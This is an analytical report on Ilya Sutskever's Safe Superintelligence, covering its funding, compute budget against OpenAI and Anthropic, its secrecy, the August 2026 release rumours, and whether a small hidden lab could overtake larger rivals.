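The companies have not disclosed what SSI owes in return. If SSI moves its main work from Google's chips to NVIDIA's, it will have to adapt its software, learn to run large training jobs on the new machines, and spend heavily for as long as it uses them. Reflection AI, another neolab, rents computing for $150 million a month, according to FutureSearch. At that rate, $5 billion would last 33 months if SSI spent it on nothing else, though SSI's terms may be quite different.

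FutureSearch's median forecast is that SSI will have raised $12.5 billion in total by the end of 2028, about $4.5 billion more than now. To raise the additional money, SSI will need to persuade investors that its larger experiments worked. It could do this privately, as it did with NVIDIA, so another round would not necessarily force a public release. But SSI would find it harder to keep going after a disappointing result, because it would be paying for a large computer while it looked for a better idea.

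### Are SSI's investors pressing for a product?

When Sutskever launched SSI, he said it would be "fully insulated" from the demands of a complicated product and from a "competitive rat race", Newcomer reported. In August 2026, Globes claimed that some investors were pressing for progress towards a launch, which appears to contradict him. The newspaper listed NVIDIA, Alphabet, Sequoia, Greenoaks and several others as investors, but did not say which were pressing.

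One investor's public remark is slightly better evidence. Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides, announced that SSI's first model was coming within days, a claim FutureSearch describes as a prominent investor's remark on a podcast. Baker may have wanted a launch, or he may have been repeating something he had heard. The launch did not happen, so if investors pressed for one that summer, Sutskever resisted them.

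Some investors in neolabs say they want patience. David Cahn of Sequoia, which has invested in SSI, said he was interested in a 22-year-old who would spend the next ten years trying to find artificial general intelligence. He was referring to the founders of a different company, but the ten-year span suggests that Sequoia does not back only labs that are close to a product. *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, Mint's reprint of a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article, quotes Cahn and also notes that Sutskever had been unusually direct with investors about his intentions and had promised neither a breakthrough nor revenue.

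The reported pressure by itself does little to weaken SSI's claim, but the need to raise more money weakens it further. SSI has no customers or customer deadlines, but it depends on a handful of large investors, any of whom could decline to invest again. Their influence before the next funding round depends on board seats and voting rights, which SSI has not made public. FutureSearch gives a 38 per cent chance that SSI will show the public nothing through 2028, the most likely outcome in its forecast, but it also says that this will be "immensely difficult" for a company with this much funding.

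### The contest for researchers

SSI has not used its money to build a large staff. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by JNS, counted about 20 employees in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each had more than 1,000. SSI's $32 billion valuation came to $1.6 billion per employee. In the summer of 2026, StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* put the staff at around 33, while Globes counted more than 50 in August and FutureSearch gives about 50. The lower figure may be out of date, and any outside count is doubtful because SSI discourages staff from naming it on LinkedIn.

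Such a small company can lose a lot when one person leaves. Sutskever has confirmed that Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. He told Patel that SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation at the time, and that he refused the offer but his co-founder, in a sense, accepted. That co-founder, Daniel Gross, was then SSI's chief executive. He left for Meta's new Superintelligence Labs, and Sutskever took over his job. Patel had suggested that a co-founder would be unlikely to leave if the lab were making great discoveries. Sutskever replied that Gross had gained a lot of money in the near term by moving, and that nobody else from SSI had gone to Meta.

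His reply is plausible, but it doesn't settle Patel's point. SSI shares may be worth a lot on paper, but employees can't easily sell them, whereas Meta can pay in cash and publicly traded shares. Someone who thought SSI's research was failing would take Meta's offer, but someone who thought it was promising could also prefer the certain money. Gross's departure is therefore weak evidence about the research either way.

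Mint reported that by January 2026 the heads of the largest technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire AI experts, though it did not attribute that figure to Meta in particular. Even at $300 million each, SSI's 20 employees in 2025 would have cost $6 billion, less than a fifth of its valuation. So investors were paying for more than the chance to sell the team to a bigger company.

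Sutskever's refusal to sell SSI to Meta may explain why Meta hired Gross separately, but it cannot explain much of Meta's other heavy recruiting soon afterwards. Meta bid for SSI because it already wanted researchers, and it would probably have kept hiring if he had accepted, since 20 people could not have staffed a frontier lab. The competition for researchers also hurt labs that had nothing to do with the failed purchase. Thinking Machines Lab lost one of its founders to Meta in October 2025 and two more to OpenAI in January 2026.

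SSI has sought few famous researchers. From public information, FutureSearch could confirm only two former senior staff of the three biggest labs at SSI. Its median forecast for August 2027 was three, while it expects Reflection AI to have 14 by then. SSI reveals so little that the count may miss people, but a company of about 50 cannot have taken many researchers from any other company.

### Does SSI divert resources from commercial labs?

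SSI could slow companies that race for customers a little if it draws people and money away from them. In money terms, the effect looks tiny. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. SSI took more than two years to raise $8 billion, 1.1 per cent of that amount.

That comparison is a little unfair to the argument, because the money in SSI would not otherwise have gone into Amazon's data centres. Much of it comes from venture funds, which choose among start-ups. American AI start-ups raised $222 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures reported by Mint, so SSI's $2 billion that year was 0.9 per cent of the total. Radical Ventures puts the cumulative funding of the frontier labs at nearly $400 billion, fifty times what SSI has raised. OpenAI was reportedly raising $11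 billion in November 2026, more than SSI has ever raised. Even so, OpenAI had reportedly asked its investors not to back several rivals, including SSI.

Some of SSI's money also goes back to the companies it might have weakened. Whatever SSI pays for TPUs goes to Google, which develops its own AI models, and NVIDIA sells to most of the field. Radical Ventures thinks the main constraint on neolabs is now guaranteed access to compute for several years rather than capital, so a chip that SSI uses is one that a commercial lab has to do without. However, SSI's share is only a fraction of a gigawatt, so few labs would notice the loss.

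Sutskever is the best argument that SSI has diverted talent from commercial labs. He helped produce several of the field's main advances, and he has not worked for a commercial lab since May 2024. OpenAI might have moved faster if he had stayed, though he might also have argued for more caution there. But he kept working on capabilities, which SSI's founders promised to advance as fast as possible. Even a large diversion would therefore mainly have moved research to a company without launch dates, which could ease commercial racing without delaying superintelligence.

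### How much of the neolab wave did SSI cause?

SSI may have had a larger effect by showing other researchers that they could raise money without a product. In September 2024, three months after it was founded, it raised $1 billion while promising not to sell anything. Seven months later it still had no product, but its valuation was more than six times as high.

Many new labs followed. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. If that count includes SSI's $8 billion, SSI accounts for more than a third of the money. Other counts use different definitions. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion. In a GeekWire column, Oren Etzioni counted only a dozen labs without a product, which had raised more than $29 billion. Over half of that went to Project Prometheus, whose founders include Jeff Bezos.

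Some of the newer labs closely resemble SSI. Ineffable Intelligence, led by David Silver, also aims to build superintelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, put its value at $5 billion. Flapping Airplanes had no product idea when it approached investors in 2025. It raised $180 million in January 2026 and later another $1 billion, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. Discovery Loop, co-founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, raised $1.2 billion in its first round with a team of 43, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Unlike SSI, it has begun to share early results with a small group of companies.

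Radical Ventures offers the most direct evidence that SSI started the wave. It found that quarterly venture funding for model developers outside the frontier labs was below $1 billion until early 2024, and that the curve "inflected at SSI". But SSI's own first round was $1 billion, enough to lift any quarter above that level even if nobody had copied it. The firm also says that most of the money came much later, and that funding sped up over the latest three quarters. The delay is compatible with imitation, since founders need time to leave their jobs, but other causes are also quite possible. Radical Ventures also has an interest in the story, because it invests in neolabs and was advertising for more founders to contact it.

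The firm says investors cite OpenAI and Anthropic as precedents. Both began as small research groups and reached valuations of hundreds of billions or more, so they show that a new team can reach the frontier, which SSI has not yet shown. Etzioni describes the labs in his table as trying to repeat OpenAI's success, and Mint says investors are looking for the next OpenAI. These accounts suggest that SSI was more an early member of the wave than its cause. Reflection AI, for example, was founded in March 2024, three months before SSI.

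A February 2026 article in Hebrew in Globes gave two further explanations, both of them motives that would have existed without SSI. Some investors thought that making existing models larger was bringing diminishing returns and that the next advance would come from deeper research, perhaps in five or ten years. Investors also wanted to secure scarce talent, and a first round of $100 million or $200 million could "lock in" a team of five to ten top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta made them huge offers.

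SSI probably made the largest rounds easier to ask for. A founder who wanted $1 billion before having a product could point to a company that had raised that much and whose valuation had then multiplied. OpenAI was not quite the same example, since investors paid its highest prices only after ChatGPT. This evidence is not enough to calculate how much of the $23 billion depended on SSI's example. It seems likely that most of these labs would have raised money anyway, though some would have raised less or had to promise a product sooner.

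To the extent that others did follow SSI, its example also diverted far more people than its own hiring did. More than 40 founders of the labs in Radical Ventures' survey came from Google DeepMind, senior researchers whom Google would presumably have liked to keep. But not all of the recruits would otherwise have worked at a commercial lab, and a student who leaves a doctorate to build a new kind of model adds to the number of people advancing capabilities. Stefano Ermon, a Stanford professor who has founded a neolab, told the Wall Street Journal that he had never seen so much turnover in academia and that it might become harder to train the next generation.

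The new labs can also intensify the commercial race without selling anything, because their bids for researchers and chips raise prices, and labs that depend on sales then need more revenue to keep up. The diversion may also be temporary. Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority of neolabs to end up only slightly better than the alternatives, which he thinks is not enough to matter. Radical Ventures expects the staff of failed neolabs to join the incumbents, so commercial labs may eventually get many of these researchers back, along with whatever they have learned.

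## What SSI keeps secret and what outsiders can infer

SSI has hired staff and raised money while telling the public almost nothing, though most young AI companies seek publicity because it helps them do both. Outsiders have to judge it from a few reports, what its investors and suppliers let slip, and guesses about why it is so secretive.

### Where the reports of secrecy come from

The best-known details all come from one Wall Street Journal article of March 2025. Israel Hayom (2025) retold it on 6 March, and JNS reprinted that version. The retelling's wording closely matches the Journal passages that the blogger lennxa copied in *This Scientist Left OpenAI Last Year*.

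The Journal's evidence varied by practice. SSI's 223-word mission statement is public on its website. Several "knowledgeable people" said that SSI discouraged staff from naming it on LinkedIn. Only one person described the strictest rule, which is that job candidates who come for an interview must first leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks mobile and Wi-Fi signals. It isn't known what SSI asks employees or other visitors to do with their phones.

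Later articles add little. CTech's *Safe Superintelligence is valued at $32B* described a company with no logo, no public roadmap and almost no trace on LinkedIn. The last detail supports the claim about LinkedIn, since readers can check it by searching the site. Technology Magazine (2025) repeated the story of the cage but named no other source, so it adds no evidence for the story. It also placed SSI in San Francisco, although the company's American office is in Palo Alto.

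If the story is true, SSI is probably worried about hacked phones as well as careless candidates. An ordinary locker would stop candidates from taking photographs, but a Faraday cage also stops a hacked phone from transmitting while its owner is in the building. Candidates can still remember what they hear, so SSI presumably also limits what it tells them.

SSI's lack of published research is easier to confirm than the story of the cage. According to 机器之心, the company's website for a long time offered only the mission statement and a way to apply for jobs.

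### Four possible reasons for the secrecy

SSI has not publicly explained its secrecy. The simplest explanation is that it is protecting an idea. The Journal, citing people close to the company, reported that Sutskever had told associates he had stopped using the methods he and his colleagues used at OpenAI and had found a "different mountain to climb". If SSI's main advantage is an idea, a rival with a thousand employees and far more chips might copy it quickly.

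A company in that position would hide its methods from everyone except people who could offer something it needed, and would become less secretive once rivals had found the idea themselves. SSI's behaviour fits this so far. Sutskever would not discuss the method with Patel, but NVIDIA saw some of the research before it invested. Spying is also a real danger. In October 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #190* that OpenAI had caught an employee planting a physical bug. Keeping job candidates' phones in a cage would not stop an employee from doing this.

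Sutskever may also want to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, a concern he has had for at least a decade. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, he emailed his co-founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He argued that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe one. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. For the time being he favoured sharing, because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk sued the company.

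He wrote the email about OpenAI eight years before SSI existed, so it shows only that he had a principled reason for secrecy before he had this company to protect. A later remark suggests that he feared governments. In 2023 he told his OpenAI team they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence, because governments everywhere would want it so badly that the scientists would need protection. Fortune (2025) took this from excerpts of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which relies on people who were present.

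A lab with this motive would keep its methods secret even after they had lost their commercial value. It would decide whom to show them to based on trust, and it would publish any safety findings that helped others without making their systems more powerful. SSI has published no safety findings, which counts against this explanation. However, Sutskever thinks that better generalisation might make a system both more capable and easier to align. If SSI is working on that, it may have no safety research it could publish separately. SSI also showed its work to NVIDIA, which supplies most of its rivals. This too counts against the explanation, although NVIDIA presumably had to promise confidentiality.

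A wish to avoid hype is a weaker explanation for SSI's secrecy. A company that disliked hype would make modest claims, ask its investors to keep quiet and correct exaggerated stories about itself. SSI has a plain website, which fits this explanation, but it opens the text there by announcing that superintelligence is within reach, and in July 2026 it joined NVIDIA in advertising how secret its research was. Secrecy can also produce hype. While SSI was raising money, James Cham of Bloomberg Beta, a venture firm that had not invested in it, said, "Everyone is curious about exactly what he's pushing," a remark BGR picked up from the Journal.

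SSI may be hiding a lack of results. If so, it would avoid showing its work to anyone able to judge it, raise money mainly from investors who had not examined that work, and start to lose employees who knew the truth. Daniel Gross did leave, but he had a large financial reason to go, and NVIDIA invested after examining the work. Because NVIDIA would earn much of its money back through chip sales, its investment makes complete failure less likely but doesn't show that SSI has made a breakthrough.

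A lab can also have few results without being deceptive. Sutskever said openly in November 2025 that he did not know how to build the system he wanted. A promising lab and a stuck one might both keep quiet about small experiments, and an outsider could not easily tell them apart.

Of the four possible motives for SSI's secrecy, protecting an idea has the best support, though SSI probably also has some fear of what others would do with it. Neither motive requires SSI to hide its safety rules. It could say who has the authority to stop a training run, and what test result would make them do so, without revealing how its system learns.

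### How information still gets out

Investors talk publicly about SSI more than any other source does. They hear about plans before the public does, and some give interviews. But they profit when others think highly of SSI, and they may know little about its technical work. An investor who looks at the research and then puts in more money provides better evidence than one who praises it on a podcast, because the first could lose a lot of money by being wrong.

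NVIDIA is the only outside company known to have described seeing SSI's research. In its joint announcement with SSI, NVIDIA mentioned its "rare access" and said SSI had been pursuing a new research direction towards "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence". NVIDIA's engineers could probably judge whether SSI's method would run well on a much larger computer, and perhaps whether its early experiments were convincing. The announcement doesn't specify who saw the research, how long they had or what they saw.

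NVIDIA's praise is also carefully limited. The company did not claim to have seen a working superintelligence or a proof that one would be safe. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, credited Sutskever with past breakthroughs and said he was excited to see what new ones SSI "will discover". A routine legal notice at the end of the announcement warned that expectations about the partnership and the technology might prove materially wrong.

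Cloud suppliers know the size and timing of a customer's computing jobs. If SSI trained a large model on Google's chips, Google could probably tell that a large job was running, though not what the model had learned. Google would normally keep a customer's records confidential, so the public has learned only that SSI used the chips. Google also builds competing models, so a rival may know far more than the public about the scale of SSI's experiments.

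Chip orders give outsiders a rougher version of the same information. SSI's planned tenfold increase in computing shows that it expects to run much larger experiments, but not how large they will be or whether they will work. An order is still fairly good evidence that the company has moved beyond theory, because few researchers would want that much computing power for work that needs little of it.

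Former SSI employees know the most, but there are few of them, and confidentiality agreements probably restrict what they can say. Outsiders can only see who leaves and where they go. If five of SSI's fifty employees left for rival labs in one month, that would suggest trouble.

Job advertisements can reveal a change of plan early. If SSI advertised for sales staff, or for engineers to keep a service running for customers, it would probably be preparing a release. Advertisements for specialists in programming new chips would fit the NVIDIA deal and would not be evidence of a planned product. SSI can also recruit through personal contacts, so a lack of advertisements proves very little.

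### The rumours of August 2026

In August 2026 people combined scraps of information into a story that SSI was about to release a model capable of continual learning. 机器之心 and Globes reported most of the steps on 26 August.

| When | Claim | What kind of claim it was |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, says on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that SSI plans to release its first model that month | Statement by a named investor about someone else's plan |
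| 25 August | Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, posts that he has access to a new model, which will be the most important release of the year | First-hand statement about a model he does not name |
| Later on 25 August | Andrew Curran, an AI commentator, says that a lab outside the top group has made a breakthrough in continual learning | Anonymous rumour, which Curran himself calls unverified |
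| 25–26 August | Observers decide that Casado and Curran both mean SSI | Guess |
| Reported 26 August | A University of Toronto researcher posts that he has tried a model from an unnamed, low-profile company | First-hand statement about an unnamed company |
| Reported 26 August | Unnamed experts claim that SSI has already launched its model secretly, for testing by people close to Sutskever | Anonymous rumour |

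Of the named people in the table, only Baker mentioned SSI. His fund's stake gave him a way to learn of the plan and a reason to want others excited about it. Even if he reported it correctly, the plan could be delayed, as research plans often are.

The case for linking Casado's post to SSI was that his firm, a16z, had invested in the company, so he might well see its model early. The firm had also publicly supported this kind of research. Its *Why we need continual learning* called the field some of the most important work happening in AI. Casado would plausibly be enthusiastic about such a model, but this doesn't show that he had access to one, and venture capitalists may get early access to models from many companies.

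OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days after Casado's post, and Meta had also just released a model. Given the timing, Astra is at least as plausible a candidate for the model in Casado's post as an SSI model that never appeared. But Astra was not an obvious choice for release of the year. Willison (2026) quoted the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose general index put Astra level with OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Anthropic's best. Casado may have been judging Astra by another measure or describing a different model.

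Curran's rumour could have been about any of several dozen labs. Observers linked it to SSI largely because Sutskever had said he wanted AI to keep learning on the job. His interest is a reason to suspect that SSI was working on the problem, but it is much weaker evidence that SSI had solved it.

The whole story could be improbable even if each guess in it was plausible, because all the guesses had to be right. Suppose a reader gave a 60 per cent chance to each of four claims: that Casado's model came from SSI, that Curran's lab was SSI, that the breakthrough was real, and that the release was days away. If the claims were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. They were not fully independent, so the right figure could be higher.

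Press coverage hid much of this uncertainty. 机器之心 put a question mark in its headline and reported that Casado had shared no test results and that nobody had verified Curran's claim. But the article's summary said, without caveats, that SSI was about to hand in its exam paper. The same day, Globes reported SSI's "apparent solution" and the experts' belief that the model would keep its safety restraints. Within about a day, Casado's praise for an unnamed model had become reports that SSI had apparently solved two hard problems, though nobody had published a test.

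The Toronto researcher wrote that the model knew everything about him and everything he had written in the previous 15 years. His account does not show continual learning, because a conventional model could give the same impression by searching his old posts and keeping the results in its context, without changing any of its weights. To show continual learning, someone would have to teach the model something new, remove the source material and check later that it could still recall it.

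SSI could have stopped the speculation by saying that it had no release planned for August, but Sutskever stayed silent. A secretive lab has good reason to stay silent even about false rumours, because if it denied each one, people would take its silence about the next as confirmation. SSI avoids this by never commenting, but outsiders then learn nothing from its silence, since it would be silent whether a rumour was true or false. They have to rely on people who are willing to talk, many of whom own shares or want an audience.

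SSI did not release a model in August. This is evidence against Baker's date, but only weak evidence against SSI's research, because SSI itself had not promised anything. It also doesn't disprove the claim that SSI had solved continual learning, since the company could have decided to keep the model to itself.

### What nobody outside can check about safety

Sutskever gave one of his few public explanations of SSI's safety goal when he launched the company. GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes him as saying he meant "safe like nuclear safety as opposed to safe as in 'trust and safety'". Trust and safety is internet companies' term for work such as removing abusive posts. He therefore wants to prevent catastrophes rather than offensive answers. But nuclear safety also depends on inspectors who can enter a plant and operators who report accidents, and SSI has announced nothing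 comparable.

SSI appears to have published no safety framework, the document in which a developer lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. No outside evaluator has said publicly that it has tested SSI's systems, and the company seems to have released no incident reports. SSI also doesn't appear to have a grade in any public safety index, and a grader who relied on published documents would have almost nothing to assess. SSI may have strict internal rules and careful testers, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

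Other frontier labs publish considerably more. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 with a safety report that Zvi called "robust" before he had reviewed it in detail. OpenAI has let in embedded evaluators and published how the perplexity of its base models changed over time. In December, Zvi reported that Anthropic had voluntarily taken steps towards the rules its chief executive wanted in legislation.

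Part of this difference is reasonable, because labs usually write safety reports about models they are releasing, and SSI has released none. But danger can arise before release. The September pause at OpenAI covered training and evaluation, which labs without products also do. SSI could have a serious accident during training, and there might be no customer or outside tester to notice it.

Published documents do not prove that a lab is safe either. In the same issue that welcomed Google's report, Zvi wrote that the safety culture at the labs was broken and that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without a good explanation. Still, employees and outsiders can notice when a lab breaks a specific published promise. SSI's promise to keep safety ahead of capabilities is too vague for anyone to check in this way.

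## Whether a small hidden lab could leap ahead

SSI hides its research, so anyone worried about a surprise leap has to judge what a company of its size could do. The $8 billion it has raised looks small beside its rivals' budgets. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Sutskever argues that such comparisons make SSI look weaker than it is.

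### Sutskever's argument

In November 2025 Patel asked Sutskever how SSI, without a frontier lab's compute, would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer (the network design behind today's language models). Sutskever replied that SSI's compute for research was "really not that small". SSI had raised $3 billion by then, and he granted that other companies had raised much more. But he said those companies use a lot of their compute for inference, which means running finished models for users, and that their big loans were for inference too. He added that they commit staff to products and spread their remaining compute over many projects and several kinds of data. As a result, he said, the difference in research compute is a lot smaller than the difference in budgets.

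He also argued that testing a new idea takes less compute than building the best system. He and his colleagues built AlexNet on two GPUs. No experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he guessed would equal about two of today's. He added that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was arguably not the most compute-heavy project of its time. He said researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to convince anyone, whereas computers are now large and the industry has "more companies than ideas".

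Sutskever accepted that when everyone uses the same approach, the lab with more compute has a big advantage. But he claimed that SSI had enough compute to prove that its own, different approach was correct.

His examples support only part of this. AlexNet came from three people at a university, but Google researchers designed the transformer and OpenAI developed o1. In those two cases a large company made the breakthrough with a small part of its compute, and such a company can run many more small experiments than SSI can. The examples are also all successes, so they don't show how often an idea works on eight GPUs but fails on eight thousand. Patel pointed out that the transformer became famous only after researchers had validated it at increasing levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed.

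### SSI's budget against its rivals'

Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources used in AI, allow a rough test of the argument. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

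If SSI had spread its $3 billion over three years and spent it all on compute, it would have had $1 billion a year, against roughly $17 billion for OpenAI's total compute in 2025. About $9 billion of OpenAI's total was for research. Sutskever was therefore right that including inference exaggerates the gap, but OpenAI would still have had about nine times as much for research. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that "it's a question of what you do with it". If OpenAI split $9 billion evenly among nine projects, each would get as much as SSI's single project. But OpenAI could move money quickly to whichever project started to work.

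The argument is weaker for Anthropic, which published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Serving paying customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier, according to calculations in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion in those six months, about three quarters of all the money SSI has raised.

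| Lab and period | Compute for research and training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $9 billion | Projection used by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About $25 billion | Half of the $50 billion for all compute reported by Epoch AI; the half is an assumption |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | Estimate by Tom's Hardware |
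| SSI, per year, as of late 2025 | About $1 billion | Assumes $3 billion spread over three years, all for compute |
| SSI, per year, as of late 2026 | About $2.7 billion | Assumes $8 billion spread over three years, all for compute |

These figures are rough. OpenAI's come partly from press reports and projections, and the even split depends on how the OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own customers are counted. Anthropic's total includes its staff's everyday use of Claude. SSI has not published its spending, and its figure rests on the generous assumption that it pays no salaries and still has all the money it raised. Even so, OpenAI's research compute in 2026 is about nine times SSI's, and Anthropic's is more than four times SSI's if its first-half rate continues.

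Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models it never released. SSI could afford final runs of that size, but it would struggle to pay for as much experimentation beforehand.

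Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, managed with far less. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip many experiments because they can see what has worked for the leaders. If SSI is climbing a "different mountain", it can use fewer of its rivals' results and must spend more on experiments that fail.

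### Gains that appear only at scale

Sutskever's argument assumes that a small experiment can show whether an idea is good. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It studies algorithmic progress in the pre-training of language models, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same compute, and finds that the gains depended heavily on scale. Developers who kept moving to the largest computers saw efficiency improve by a factor in the tens of thousands, while smaller developers saw it improve at a rate much closer to that of hardware. A method that is transformative on a large computer may therefore look modest in a small experiment. The paper concludes that limits on compute make such methods harder to discover as well as to use.

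*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this effect in a simple model. Economists conventionally write

C = A × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. In this formula, a method that is ten times better always makes the system ten times more capable. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better methods now help only a lab that has enough compute to use them. With made-up numbers for three labs, the second formula gives these capabilities:

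| Training compute | Old method (A = 10) | New method (A = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Small computer (T = 10) | 100 | 100 |
| Medium computer (T = 100) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Large computer (T = 1,000) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

A lab with the small computer would see no benefit from the new method and might well abandon it. If it kept using the method and bought ten times the compute, as SSI plans to do by July 2027, its capability would rise a hundredfold. It would then match a rival with ten times its compute that still used the old method. A lab that scales late could therefore surprise everyone, including its own staff. But once the rival adopted the new method, it would be ten times as capable as the smaller lab.

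Real methods probably lie between the two formulas, and researchers disagree about how much scale matters. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) considered whether better methods had changed the scaling exponents, which describe how fast a model's errors fall as it gets more parameters or data. If they had, the benefit of better methods would grow with scale. The paper found the effect so small that it left it out of its main model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sides with Gundlach and colleagues, saying they show "conclusively" that the conventional formula is wrong.

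It also offers an explanation more favorable to SSI, which is that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because companies were buying larger computers. If so, someone who looked for methods that work at small scale might find them. Sutskever's interest in how people learn fits this possibility. He told Patel that a teenager learns to drive after about ten hours of practice. If SSI built a model that learned a new skill from so little practice, the advantage could be obvious on a small computer, because the test would measure how much practice the model needed. The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues concerns pre-training, so it may not apply to such a method.

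Sutskever himself said that human neurons may do more computing than people think, which could make matching human learning harder. His co-founder Levy seems to think a large computer is essential. "Deep learning happens when a small, cracked team operates a big computer," he wrote after the NVIDIA deal, in a post that Dina quoted ("cracked" is slang for extremely skilled). Even if SSI's small tests went well, SSI cannot know from them whether the gain will grow, hold or shrink on the new machines.

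### How long rivals would need to catch up

In 2026 the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months. That gap is a useful first guess at how long a lead lasts in AI, though it may not apply to a hidden lab whose models learn in a new way.

Denain and Wu list several ways ideas spread. Researchers read publications and hear rumours. Competitors analyse how a model behaves, or train their own models on its answers (distillation). Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A lab can also learn that something is possible and concentrate its efforts there, as other labs did with reasoning models after o1, including DeepSeek in January 2025.

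Most of these routes are closed to rivals while SSI releases nothing, because they cannot distil a model they cannot use. Even after a release, distillation might not reveal the learning method, which rivals would want most. A rival could train its own model on all of the SSI system's answers about medicine without discovering how the system learned medicine so quickly. Copying the method could therefore take longer than four months, or much less if one of the few people who understood it joined a rival.

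Rivals could also find the idea themselves. Sutskever's complaint that everyone had started to do the same thing implies that in 2025 few people were searching where SSI was. That has probably changed, since continual learning became a popular goal for new labs and their investors in 2026. Sutskever also told Patel that not all machine learning ideas "are discussed freely", which presumably applies to other companies too. One of them may already have a similar method without SSI knowing.

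### AI systems that do the research

Large labs increasingly use their own models to do some of their research, an advantage that did not exist when Sutskever and two colleagues could transform the field with two GPUs. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and the exact share is doubtful because Anthropic used its own models to rate it, but the increase is too large to ignore.

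Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company selling shares has reasons to describe an ambitious plan, but it must also warn investors about real risks.

AI-driven research needs a lot of compute. Anthropic estimated that it took about 12 per cent of the company's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If Anthropic was spending on that compute at its average rate for the first half of the year, 12 per cent came to roughly $120 million a month. If SSI spread $8 billion over three years, it would have only about $220 million a month for everything.

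SSI can pay for access to other companies' released models and get part of the same benefit, but it would have to send its secret code and ideas to a competitor's servers. It could instead run open models on its own machines, which would protect its secrets but probably give it a weaker assistant. The more useful AI systems become for research, the more SSI's secrecy puts it at a disadvantage, unless its own system turns out to be the best researcher.

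Patel suggested to Sutskever that a very efficient learner might become superhuman at AI research and then improve its own learning method. In that case, a lead of a few months could grow before anyone copied it. But under the second formula in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, even a sudden leap in the quality of methods cannot raise capability without limit until the lab has the compute to use them. SSI's system might therefore design a better successor that SSI lacks the compute to train.

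### From an idea to a full-scale system

A few researchers can develop an idea in secret using a small number of chips, but they cannot easily hide the construction of a system that competes with the largest models, because someone has to supply the chips, buildings and electricity.

Those suppliers would probably know of such a project months in advance. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its current revenue to computing capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and that it pays more for capacity at short notice. Anthropic has also signed up for roughly $800 billion of future capacity. SSI would have to bid against such buyers, so it could not run a new method on a computer the size of OpenAI's within a month of discovering it.

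SSI would be years behind OpenAI in electrical power even if it reached the 0.29 gigawatts that FutureSearch forecasts for the end of 2028. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. SSI would therefore be using about as much power in 2028 as OpenAI did in 2024, though newer chips would do more computation with it.

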